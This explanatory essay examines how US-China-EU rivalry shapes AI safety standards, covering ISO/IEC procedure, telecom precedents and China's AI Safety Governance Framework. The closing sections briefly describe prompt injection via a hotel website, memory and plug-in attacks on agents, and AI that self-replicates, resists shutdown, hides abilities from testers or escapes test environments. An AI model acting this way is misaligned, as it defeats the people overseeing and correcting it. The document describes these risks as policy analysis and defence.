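# How great-power rivalry shapes the safety content of international AI standards

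## How AI standards are made and what rivalry could do to them

A technical standard for artificial intelligence is a document that gives rules or guidance for building, testing, securing or managing AI systems. A committee writes it and a recognised standards body approves it, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Standards still matter because legislators tend to write in general terms about adequate testing or appropriate oversight and leave the detail to engineers. The United States, China and the European Union have each made AI standards part of their technology strategies, and they compete to write the standards. Some standards have safety content, meaning passages that name a harm from AI and set out how to assess, prevent or limit it.

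Countries usually compete over standards for commercial and political reasons. In a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Zhu lists lower costs for an industry whose products work together, access to markets that require conformity, and the chance to spread a country's own values and preferred technology. Competition for these benefits could improve the safety content of standards, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

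### Who writes a standard

The two main international standards organisations, ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission), define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by Roberts and Ziosi that draws on 50 interviews with standards experts, adopts that definition. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) defines a standard similarly and specifies that compliance is not compulsory. Both definitions exclude industry consortia's benchmarks and government AI institutes' guidance, although these often serve the same purpose and appear faster.

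ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee, SC 42. Its secretariat is at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private non-profit organisation in New York. ANSI also houses the secretariat of the parent committee, JTC 1, according to ISO/IEC's *Consolidated JTC 1 Supplement 2023*. Roberts and Ziosi counted 45 participating countries and 25 observers in SC 42.

A country takes part in ISO or IEC through its national body, which casts the country's one vote in the joint committees. The national body is ANSI for the United States and the Standardization Administration of China for China. The EU has no vote of its own, but its member states vote separately. Kerry (2024) notes in the Brookings Institution report *Small Yards, Big Tents* that their representatives hold most of the secretariat positions in ISO and IEC.

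Most of the drafting happens in working groups, one level below where the votes are held. National bodies appoint the experts in these groups, many of whom are company employees. Under ISO/IEC's procedural rules (2026), these experts act in a personal capacity and do not officially represent the body that appointed them. Chairs and project leaders must also set aside any national position.

That arrangement gives companies considerable room for influence. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology firms place experts on several national committees at once and so influence several votes. One said that Big Tech pays people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil-society experts struggle to find five. Interviewees said that other firms, such as OpenAI, are largely absent, partly because AI models, unlike internet devices, can work without a shared standard.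 A position submitted in a country's name may therefore have started in a company, which makes it harder to tell what the government wanted.

### From proposal to publication

An ISO/IEC text normally passes through six stages:

1. Proposal. A national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a project. Members usually have 12 weeks to vote, and several countries must also promise to send experts.
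2. Working draft. The experts in a working group write and revise a text until they agree on it.
3. Committee draft. National bodies comment on the text, usually over eight weeks. Most of the argument about technical content between countries belongs here, and a text may go round more than once.
4. Enquiry draft. All national bodies vote over 12 weeks and may attach technical comments.
5. Final draft. A last vote takes six weeks. The committee can no longer make technical changes.
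6. Publication.

The ISO catalogue marks a project's progress with numbers from ISO's *Stage codes*: 10 for the proposal, 20 for the working draft, 30 for the committee draft and 40 for the enquiry. A chair may skip the committee draft, and a text that needs no technical change after the enquiry goes straight to publication. A topic that is not yet ready can stay in an optional preliminary stage for up to 24 months.

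ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote within 36 months, with a single extension of up to 12 months. Roberts and Ziosi give 18, 24 or 36 months as the normal development times. AI changes faster than that, so a committee that starts work when a model is released may not publish its standard until several newer models have replaced it.

ISO and IEC committees work by consensus, which the two bodies define as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". The opposition has to come from an important part of the interests concerned, and the committee must try to reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity. A delegation that keeps objecting has a right to be heard and to appeal, but it has no veto, and the leadership may record the objection and carry on. Nottingham, who writes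 on internet standards, quotes a US government circular that similarly describes consensus as general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. In ISO and IEC, the chair and the secretary decide together whether an objection is serious enough to count as sustained opposition. The secretariat nominates the chair, which gives countries a reason to want secretariats.

A committee that cannot agree on a full standard can publish a weaker type of document instead. It may publish a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing or when a draft standard fails its vote. It may issue a Publicly Available Specification, which lasts at most six years, to meet an urgent market need. A Technical Report can contain only information, not requirements or recommendations. Two Technical Specifications may offer competing solutions to the same problem, provided neither conflicts with an existing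 International Standard. These formats let committees publish work early, but they also let rivals publish their own approaches without resolving their disagreement.

### How a voluntary document gains force

A standard gains force most directly when a law refers to it. The law can require companies to follow the standard or reward them for doing so. The EU rewards companies for following harmonised standards, which are European standards that the European Commission requests to support a particular law. Authorities presume that a company following one meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity. A company may show that it meets those requirements in another way, but then it bears the burden of proof.

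An auditor certifies that a company follows a standard, and companies seek the certificate because buyers demand it. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, has begun to spread this way, though Roberts and Ziosi found that most international AI standards have low adoption. In some industries a dominant buyer can force its suppliers to certify, but general-purpose AI models have customers in every sector, so no single buyer has that power. A certificate for a particular model may also lose its value once the developer updates the model.

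Trade law also gives international standards force. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations. If a government does so for a legitimate purpose, its rule is rebuttably presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. Exporters therefore gain a legal advantage when their country's practice becomes the international standard. But the obligation does not apply where the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, and the treaty lists national security among those objectives. A government that wants to depart from an international AI standard can usually find grounds to do so.

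### Three ways of organising the work

In the United States, industry leads the development of standards, with companies and other interested parties working in many separate, mostly sectoral organisations coordinated by ANSI. The federal government's main role is to bring the parties together and take part in the work, through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The exception is national security, where the American standards strategy reserves a leading role for the government. Kerry, a former acting secretary of the Commerce Department, warned in 2024 that a broad reading of that exception could weaken the country's commitment to industry-led standards.

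Zhu calls China's system "enterprise-led and state-guided", while Kerry calls it state-driven and stresses the Communist Party's leadership over it. The two accounts are compatible, because companies and research institutes write the standards while the state sets the plans, supports the work and publishes the result. The Standardization Administration, which sits under the State Administration for Market Regulation, sets up technical committees. One of them, TC260, handles cybersecurity under the guidance of the internet regulator and drafts many of the AI texts. The state's role also shows in how China counts its output. In Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), the market regulator takes credit for leading work on 29 general standards and for coordinating 15 technical bodies on 49 more for particular sectors.

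The EU ties standards to legislation. The Commission sends the European standards organisations a request that sets content requirements and a deadline. JTC 21, a joint committee of two of these organisations, CEN and CENELEC, handles the work on AI. Under a 2022 amendment to the standardisation regulation, only representatives of national bodies may decide whether to accept such a request and adopt the resulting standard, though company experts still draft it. Once a harmonised standard is published, national bodies must withdraw any conflicting standards. According to Kerry, only 20 per cent of European standards begin with a Commission request, but the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, relies on requested standards for much of its technical detail. The standardisation regulation is under revision, and KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape* gave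 the end of the third quarter of 2026 as the Commission's target for a proposal.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, such as dangerous medical advice from a chatbot. The harm may come from an accident, misuse or the system's own behaviour. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, such as a hacker trying to steal the chatbot's underlying model. The two overlap because an attacker may tamper with a system to make it do harm. In recent American and British usage, "AI security" also covers the national-security risks that AI creates. This shift accompanied the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025.

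Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. A 2026 article in People's Daily Overseas Edition, *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* ("Are Chinese-led AI standards being used abroad?"), uses it in both senses within a few paragraphs. It means security in the description of a proposed standard against attacks on AI services, such as malicious instructions hidden in a model's input and data leaks between customers who share a service. It means safety in a passage about making humanoid robots and in-car systems safer for their users. The article also lists *anquan kexin* (安全可信) among the fields that Chinese-led standards cover. Xinhua's English report on the same announcement calls this field "security and trustworthiness", which would reasonably make an English reader think of protection against hackers.

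An English title can also give the wrong idea of what a Chinese standard covers. Zhu describes a TC260 standard titled in English *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. It mainly covers violations of core socialist values, discrimination, breaches of commercial law, infringement of people's rights, and failure to meet the needs of specific services such as medical information. Despite the word "security" in the title, little of this concerns attackers. Some of it is safety in the ordinary English sense, and some is political control of content. The only reliable way to classify a Chinese text is by the harms it covers, whatever its translated title.

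### What rivalry could do, and how to tell

Observers disagree about how much rivalry matters. Zhu argues that national interests increasingly fragment AI standardisation and may weaken ISO and IEC. Kerry warns governments against a "standardization arms race" but thinks the committees are sturdier than Zhu suggests. Participants told him that Chinese experts were often constructive, and that when China tried to game the process it had little success, because the procedures mostly weeded out weak proposals. If Kerry is right, rivalry should have no effect in many cases.

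It is hard to tell whether rivalry shaped a standard, because many standards bodies, as Roberts and Ziosi point out, publish little about who proposed or drafted a text. Besides events in the right order, a convincing case that rivalry played a part needs some evidence of the motive, such as a strategy paper, a ballot comment or a participant's account, and a reason to think that the same thing would not have happened among friendly countries.

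**Acceleration** is safety content that arrives sooner because of rivalry. The evidence would be a government or committee that takes up a hazard soon after a rival does and cites the rival's move as a reason, or a text finished in less than the normal 18 to 36 months because its sponsors wanted to be first. Advances in the technology could also explain faster work. Capable chatbots reached the public everywhere from late 2022, and that alone would have set committees to work in Washington, Beijing and Brussels. Deadlines also speed up work, both those the Commission writes into its requests and those ISO and IEC enforce by cancelling late projects. A large number of standards doesn't prove acceleration, because the total is a poor measure of safety content. Of the 78 standards that China's regulator counts, 49 serve particular sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing.

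**Dilution** is the weakening of safety content by rivalry. The best place to look for it is in successive drafts, where a required test may become a recommendation, a hazard may disappear from the list, or a planned standard may end up as a Technical Report. To attribute such a change to rivalry, one would also need evidence that the rivals took opposite sides on the passage, or that a delegation gave way for reasons that had little to do with the passage's technical merits.

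Weak text has many causes other than rivalry. Consensus softens wording in any committee, and companies resist requirements that cost them money. Laws also differ between allies. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees cited the American four-fifths rule, which treats it as a possible sign of discrimination when a protected group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most favoured group's. The interviewee said a standard that followed this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. If a committee chose vague wording to avoid this problem, the vagueness would come from a legal difference between close partners. Immature science also weakens text. Roberts and Ziosi think formal standards bodies should keep to well-established problems and leave the newest testing methods to faster institutions. A passage on frontier models may be thin only because nobody yet knew what test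 to require.

**Fragmentation** means that rivalry causes safety content, not just wording, to differ between blocs. It has occurred if a developer could not satisfy both blocs with the same safeguards and evidence, and a bloc rejected a usable international text because of who wrote it. Differences in law are the main alternative explanation. European standards bodies are adopting some ISO/IEC standards for the AI Act, but European assessors judged others inadequate for the law's purposes. Their objection was to the content and would apply whoever had led the drafting.

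The number of standards also causes fragmentation. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and describes companies that cannot tell which ones to follow. It reports that some 13 American states had issued executive orders on AI by January 2025 without defining AI consistently, a problem that had nothing to do with great-power rivalry. There is also evidence that rivals can share standards. Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told People's Daily Overseas Edition that EU bodies had adopted a Chinese-led standard on data quality as a reference for assessing compliance. Fan's institute has an interest in saying so, but if the account is right, Chinese leadership of the standard did not stop Europeans from using it.

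Contact between rivals is a separate question from the quality of the standard, because a committee can keep people talking and still produce a poor text, or produce a good one without the most important experts. Membership is weak evidence of contact. Participating countries must vote, and a national body that neither attends nor sends experts can lose its participating status, so both the United States and China have procedural reasons to stay on the list. Better evidence would be American and Chinese experts editing the same safety text, answering each other's technical comments or jointly sponsoring a project. Absence is equally ambiguous, because a government may have discouraged its experts from going, or their employer may have seen no return on the travel and staff time, as seems to be the case with some of the leading AI developers.

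## Telecom precedents in WAPI, 5G and New IP

Chinese and Western companies and governments fought over telecom standards well before AI standards became a political concern. Security played some part in their disputes over Wi-Fi encryption, 5G mobile networks and a proposed redesign of the internet's basic protocol. These cases give some evidence of how rivalry affects protective rules, but telecom standards differ from AI safety standards in ways that limit the comparison.

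### WAPI and the hole in Wi-Fi

Early Wi-Fi networks protected their traffic with WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), which was badly broken. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner traced several practical attacks on it to the designers' misuse of cryptographic building blocks (*Intercepting Mobile Communications*, 2001).

The simplest attack exploited repetition. Every device on a WEP network shared one secret key. For each packet, the sender joined that key to a 24-bit number and used the pair to generate a keystream K, a string of random-looking bits. The sender then combined K with the message P by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. There are only about 16.8 million 24-bit numbers, so a busy network could use them all within hours, and some network cards began again from zero whenever they restarted. Reusing a number produced the same K. An eavesdropper who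 caught two packets encrypted with the same K, C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, could cancel out K by computing C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂. If the eavesdropper could guess one message, they could then read the other.

China's answer was WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure), a national standard issued in 2003. Under WAPI, a central server checks the identity of both the device and the access point before they connect. Late that year the government announced that all wireless network equipment sold in China would have to support WAPI from 1 June 2004. Cromer, in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), writes that this alarmed foreign companies because they could get the technology only by negotiating a licence with one of about two dozen Chinese firms the government had picked, which were potential competitors.

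Intel said in March 2004 that it would stop shipping Wi-Fi chips to China. IT World Canada's *US gov't voices opposition to China's WLAN standard* reported that three senior American officials, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, had written to two Chinese vice premiers to call the WAPI mandate a trade barrier. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative, China agreed at a meeting in April to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI and take part in international standards work on wireless encryption. China also promised to keep its regulators out of royalty negotiations over 3G phones.

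Cromer argued that the mandate broke the WTO rule on using international standards, since the rest of the world considered Wi-Fi secure enough. The security argument was weaker than Cromer suggested, because the version of Wi-Fi that ISO and IEC had adopted by then still relied on WEP, a flawed encryption method. Cromer argued more convincingly that even if China needed stronger encryption, its government could have licensed WAPI to any manufacturer on equal terms.

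The IEEE, the engineering association that writes the Wi-Fi standards, had meanwhile been developing its own fix, 802.11i. In 2003 the Wi-Fi industry released an interim version based on a draft, and the IEEE finished the full standard in June 2004. Both 802.11i and WAPI then went to ISO and IEC on a fast track that skips the early drafting stages. Voting on WAPI ran from 7 October 2005 to 7 March 2006, according to ISO/IEC's *Specifications for Enhanced Security* (2005). InformationWeek reported that 86 per cent of the members supported 802.11i and 22 per cent supported WAPI. A Chinese standards group quoted in CERNET's *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006) gave the count as 24 votes to eight.

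The main technical objection to WAPI was secrecy. The IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *Fast Track Executive Summary Letter* (2006) complained that outside cryptographers could not review WAPI because China had not disclosed the cipher. It also said that WAPI would not work with the huge number of Wi-Fi devices already in use, and that non-Chinese companies had tried for two years to buy a WAPI device and failed. The IEEE was a competitor in this vote, and some members complained of intense lobbying, but several national bodies gave the same reasons in their ballot comments. New Zealand's national body supported 802.11i but thought that parts of WAPI could be valuable additions later.

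China published the cipher in January 2006, while voting was under way. The cipher was later accepted more widely than the rest of WAPI. Under the name SM4, it became part of an international encryption standard in June 2021 (ISO/IEC, 2021), and INCITS, the American committee for information technology standards, adopted that text unchanged (INCITS, 2022). Members that had rejected the cipher while it was undisclosed had no lasting objection once they could examine it.

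WAPI never became an international standard. In the China National Body's *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008), China refused to adopt 802.11i as a national standard because of its "security loopholes and structural weaknesses". China submitted WAPI again and withdrew it in 2011. Chinese regulators held back approval for phones with Wi-Fi, and the first iPhone officially sold in China had no Wi-Fi. From 2009 they allowed Wi-Fi on phones that also supported WAPI, and Apple and other manufacturers included both. This cost manufacturers little, and there is little sign that many people used WAPI.

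The argument continued in August 2022, when the IEEE 802.11 Working Group answered a series of Chinese objections to a newer Wi-Fi standard. China complained that the text still mentioned WEP. The engineers replied that the standard already forbade using WEP, and that its identifiers had to stay reserved so that nobody could reuse them. China also cited newly published flaws in how Wi-Fi splits and joins packets. The flaws were real, but the IEEE already had fixes in its next draft. The engineers accepted one of the first 12 comments, about a lost message that could leave two devices out of step, and both sides agreed that it posed no security risk. A commercial interest had evidently survived alongside the security complaint, since the convenor of the ISO/IEC working group that handles these texts had an e-mail address at IWNCOMM, which IT World Canada identifies as the company that developed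 WAPI's technology.

WAPI was at least partly a response to a real security problem, since WEP was already broken when China acted. But fixing WEP did not require a secret cipher or a closed list of licensors, and those were the parts of WAPI that favoured Chinese firms. The dispute also did little to improve Wi-Fi security. The IEEE developed its repair in response to published attacks, and the interim version was on sale before the Chinese mandate was due to take effect.

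### One 5G standard and many national bans

Companies from all the major powers developed the 5G standards in one organisation, 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies from Europe, North America and Asia. Their contest over channel codes later attracted the most political attention. Radio noise corrupts some of the bits in a transmission, so a channel code adds extra bits, calculated from the message, that the receiver uses to find and correct the errors. The candidates in 2016 were turbo codes, used in 4G; low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which date from the early 1960s; and polar codes, a newer invention that Huawei championed.

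LDPC and polar codes each had both Chinese and Western supporters. At a meeting in August 2016, the supporters of LDPC included Qualcomm, Intel, Samsung and Nokia, along with ZTE, Xiaomi and Oppo from China. Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia joined Huawei and China Mobile in supporting polar codes. Ericsson wanted to keep turbo codes and add LDPC for high speeds.

The arguments on record concerned cost and engineering risk. In October, AccelerComm's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which Ericsson, Orange, LG and others co-signed, warned that nobody had yet built a commercial product with polar codes and that efficient decoding hardware might be difficult. At a meeting in Reno in November, the companies agreed to use LDPC for users' data and polar codes for control signals, and both went into the single global 5G standard. Signals Research Group's *The Politics of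 5G Standardization* (2016) presents this as a last-minute agreement. Chinese internet users later treated the choice as a test of patriotism, attacking Lenovo in 2018 for having backed LDPC.

None of this affected security, because channel codes correct accidental errors and don't stop attackers. Other engineers in 3GPP wrote the security rules, which improved on those of 4G. A 4G phone may reveal its permanent subscriber number to a fake base station, which lets someone track the owner. A 5G phone can encrypt that number before sending it. This change addressed a known weakness in 4G, so great-power rivalry isn't needed to explain it. However, the encryption is optional for operators, so a network can meet the standard and still leave its customers exposed to tracking.

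Rivalry did affect who spoke in the meetings. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms. Some American companies held back from technical discussions that Huawei attended because they were unsure whether export rules covered what they said there. A rule in June 2020 gave them more freedom to take part. Huawei continued to participate throughout, while the measure aimed at it weakened American participation, at least for a time.

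The 5G standard did not cover most of what worried Western governments about Huawei. They feared that the Chinese state could order a supplier to spy or to disrupt a network, and that badly written software would give any attacker a way in. A common radio standard specifies how equipment from different makers communicates, but it cannot establish whether a particular maker writes good code or would resist its government.

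Two responses developed alongside the standard. One was assurance, meaning outside checks on the equipment and on how the supplier builds it. 3GPP wrote security tests for each type of network equipment, and the GSMA, the mobile operators' association, set up a scheme in which auditors review a supplier's development process and laboratories run the tests. Britain went further and had a dedicated centre examine Huawei's code. In 2019 the board overseeing that centre reported serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering. British security officials attributed the defects to poor practice, not to interference by the Chinese state.

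The other response was to exclude suppliers. Australia in effect barred Huawei from its 5G networks in 2018. In January 2020 the EU agreed measures under which each member state judges a supplier's links to a foreign government as well as its products, and decides what to restrict. Britain at first planned to cap Huawei's share of the network. In July 2020, after new American restrictions on Huawei's chip supply made the company's future products harder to assess, Britain told operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Huawei's equipment passed the GSMA scheme's tests that same year. This had little bearing on the British decision, because a laboratory can test a product as delivered but not later updates, replacement chips or government orders.

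5G therefore had a common technical standard but fragmented rules on who could supply the equipment. Rivalry explains much of that fragmentation, but the software defects also gave operators a reason to be cautious, whatever the maker's nationality.

### New IP and the choice of venue

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the shared set of rules for carrying data between networks. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body in which engineers take part as individuals, maintains it with support from the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry (Internet Society, 2020) proposed work on a successor at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency whose members are governments but in which companies also take part. The proposed successor, called New IP, was meant to provide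 guaranteed delivery times, more flexible addresses and "intrinsic security" for uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls.

The ITU's advisory group circulated the idea for comment. In its *Response to "LS on New IP, Shaping Future Network"* (2020), the IETF said it saw no evidence that the internet needed a replacement designed from the top down. Existing protocols already connected satellites and billions of small devices, and engineers could extend them to meet newer needs. A network with several incompatible address systems would also need translators between them, a problem New IP's sponsors said they wanted to avoid. The IETF warned that wholesale replacement would split the internet into isolated networks.

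Security barely came into that reply. The technical paper *New IP* found no complete public description of the system, only blog posts, slides and fragments, and concluded that nobody could properly compare it with the existing protocols. Both sides used security as an argument. Huawei presented it as a benefit, while *New IP Proposal to ITU-T Would Give Governments More Control*, from the American telecom industry association TIA, treated state power over the network as the danger. No test of the proposed protections settled which side was right.

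New IP's sponsors renamed it Future Vertical Communication Networks in July 2020. According to the Internet Society, the substance stayed the same, but Huawei, China Mobile and China Telecom filed a paper with the ITU on what they called fundamental differences between the two. In December, 116 delegates from 34 countries met online to decide whether an ITU study group should take up the subject. The ITU's *Executive Summary of the SG11 meeting (virtual, 18 December 2020)* (2020) records no consensus on the text, on creating the new work or even on continuing to discuss it during that study period. The delegates also declined to support their chairman's suggestion of a joint session with the IETF. The Internet Society later found elements of New IP in new proposals to other meetings, including one in September 2021 for security guidelines.

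Geopolitics influenced the dispute over New IP, but European phone companies also had practical reasons to oppose it. ETNO, their trade association, argued that nobody had shown a need for the protocol and that the ITU would duplicate the IETF's work. It also worried that operators would have to replace equipment before it had paid for itself. A similar plan from an American company would probably have met much of the same resistance.

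### How far the comparison reaches AI

Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *International "Standards" and International Governance*, distinguish two problems that standards address. In a coordination problem, parties gain by making the same choice, as with railway gauges. In a prisoner's dilemma, usually illustrated with pollution, each party does better by leaving the effort to others, although all would be better off if everyone contributed.

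Companies that agree on a telecom standard have a reason to keep to it that companies agreeing on a safety test may lack. Suppose each of two phone makers earns 3 if both adopt its own code, 2 if both adopt its rival's, and nothing if their phones cannot connect. Each will push for its own code, but once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching. Now suppose each of two AI developers can run a safety test that costs it 3 and prevents harm worth 2 to each company. If both test, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one tests, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. If neither tests, both get 0. Each company is better off skipping the test whatever the other does, so without outside pressure both skip it.

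Roberts and Ziosi apply this classification to AI and find comparatively little demand for standards that make systems work together. Most AI standards work aims to limit harm or reconcile different countries' rules. Companies usually adopt a harm-limiting standard to satisfy a regulator or customer, or to protect their reputation.

Wi-Fi security involved both safety and compatibility. Encryption protects people from harm, but a laptop and an access point must also encrypt in the same way to connect. By the time of the ISO vote, the IEEE counted more than 200 million devices capable of using 802.11i, and each one made a rival scheme less attractive. The need for compatibility therefore helped spread the protection. It does not do the same for AI safety testing, because a chatbot that nobody has tested for assistance with biological weapons can draft a customer's letter just as well.

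The telecom record is a poor guide to whether AI will end up with one global safety standard. Network effects put anyone who leaves the common 5G or internet standard at a serious disadvantage. A bloc that writes its own AI safety tests loses much less, because its developers' models will still run, although the developers may face extra paperwork abroad.

Patents are the other large difference. A company with a patented technique in a mobile standard can collect royalties on phones around the world, so it has reason to send large teams to standards meetings and fight hard over details such as channel codes. A procedure for checking whether a model resists shutdown is unlikely to earn anything comparable. Governments therefore have less money at stake in whose text is adopted, which might make agreement easier, but AI developers also have less reason to send their best people.

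A developer that sells in America, Europe and China would still rather run one set of tests than three, so it has some interest in a common standard even when its products don't need to connect with others. AI agents that deal with other companies' agents will also need shared protocols, and security rules built into those protocols could spread as Wi-Fi encryption did. Those rules would cover how agents identify themselves and exchange data, but not most of what people fear from the models themselves.

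Despite the differences, WAPI suggests a way to examine a national AI standard that a government justifies on safety grounds, which is to ask whether the protection would work without the conditions attached to it. For example, a government that had justified a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities would still need a separate defence for requiring an undisclosed test that only domestic firms may run. SM4's later acceptance also gives rivals a reason to publish their methods, since a technique that outsiders can check may outlast the dispute in which it began.

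The closest precedent for AI safety testing is probably the security assurance of 5G equipment. As with AI, suppliers had little commercial incentive to make their products secure, because a base station running poorly written software can still carry calls. Assurance also depended on trusting the supplier, which could change the product after the test. Even if American and Chinese experts agree on how to test a model for dangerous behaviour, a government that distrusts the developer could still refuse to let the model into its hospitals or power grid.

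## China's AI Safety Governance Framework from 2024 to 2026

The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's broadest official list of the dangers of AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, has issued a new version every September since 2024. The framework is voluntary, but Chinese committees use it to decide which standards to write. It classes other countries' export controls as an AI safety risk, alongside faulty models and AI help with weapons, so rivalry has clearly influenced its content. It is harder to tell whether rivalry has also changed the measures it recommends against dangerous AI.

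### Authors and structure

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, came out on 9 September 2024 during National Cybersecurity Week, an annual awareness campaign. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on Chinese technology policy, TC260 gathered views from across the AI industry, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, organized the release.

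Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to the official notice, translated by Geopolitechs, the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, brought together research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. Sheehan and Singer (2025), both at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework's acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei.

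TC260 published version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), again gives the CAC as the guiding authority. It names two contributors, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, and mentions other institutes and companies without naming them. Companies have therefore contributed to the framework, but the regulator has overseen it throughout.

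In each version, TC260 sorts the risks into classes, proposes technical countermeasures for each class, sets out governance measures for government, industry and the public, and gives guidelines for developing and using AI. Version 1.0 has two classes of risk. Inherent risks, such as biased training data or a model that invents facts, come from the technology itself. Application risks, such as fraud with faked voices, come from how people use it.

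A table at the end of version 1.0 matches risks to remedies. For the risk that AI helps someone build weapons of mass destruction, TC260 recommends that providers remove features people might abuse and trace who ends up using the system. Other pairings are weaker. The technical remedy for AI that escapes human control is emergency management for systems in government, critical infrastructure and public safety. That would help a power company whose software malfunctioned but do little about a model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere.

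### What the later versions added

Version 1.0 already covered weapons misuse and loss of control, although accounts of version 2.0 often stress its treatment of catastrophic risk. In 2024 TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and try to "seize control from humans". The advice to keep sensitive weapons data out of training sets, which Sheehan and Singer cite from version 2.0, also dates from version 1.0.

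Version 2.0 added an explanation of how the weapons-related harm could occur. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents and gives them to the model before it answers. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes at length the drafters' warning that terrorists could use these abilities to acquire weapons know-how. Retrieval weakens the original remedy because a model can look up what its developer removed from the training data. The text does not mention radiological weapons, the "R" in the Western abbreviation CBRN.

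The change on loss of control was larger. TC260 made preventing it one of the framework's governing principles and added an appendix on trustworthy AI, which states that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the attention to extreme risks one of the most important updates, according to Sheehan and Singer. But a stop button works only if the people in charge notice the problem in time and the system cannot interfere with the button, and developers cannot check either condition from a principle alone.

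Version 2.0 also addressed open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may download and modify. Version 1.0 had warned only that a flaw in a base model could pass to products built on it. The 2025 version added that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of open-weight risks, but find the remedy unsatisfying because the framework only recommends better assessment of how flaws spread. A third class of risks, called "derivative", covers wider effects on society, including job losses and data centres' use of electricity and water.

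TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) compares open and closed models more evenly. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. The company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, under rules that outsiders struggle to audit. Chinese developers publish many of the leading open-weight models, so they benefit when a government text describes the weaknesses of closed ones. The criticism is still sound, and the framework also covers the weaknesses of open models.

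The largest addition in version 3.0 concerns agents. A Chinese government policy, translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, defines agents as systems with "autonomous capabilities for perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution". TC260 divides their risks into four groups, which an agent that books business trips can illustrate:

- **Identity and permissions.** A thief hijacks the agent's login, or the employer gives it access to far more than the travel budget.
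- **Reasoning and planning.** Hidden instructions on a hotel's website replace the agent's goal with the attacker's.
- **Tools.** A compromised plug-in returns false prices or takes the payment details.
- **Memory.** A false entry, once stored, distorts every later booking.

An appendix to Version 3.0 sets out a risk-management framework for agents. It takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with three for risk grading and two for trustworthy AI. Version 3.0 also separately covers robots and other AI with a physical body, and automated cyberattacks. It briefly describes models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities from testers or break out of test environments.

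In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development as models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what humans can foresee and control. The committee's general aims include actively studying "consensus norms" (共识性准则) for catastrophic AI risks, but it does not propose a specific norm, a capability at which developers should stop, or a body to make such decisions.

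Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology support centre, said in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on version 3.0 by the state broadcaster CNR, that compliance testing still needed improvement. Wang said China urgently needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Wang's centre helped to write version 3.0, so this is good evidence that the list of hazards has grown faster than the means of testing for them.

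### How the grading scheme works

Version 1.0 called for classifying AI systems, with little detail on how to do it. It also suggested that developers register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, but gave no number. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risk. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that an assessor considers where people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is. The assessor then grades the risk as low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious.

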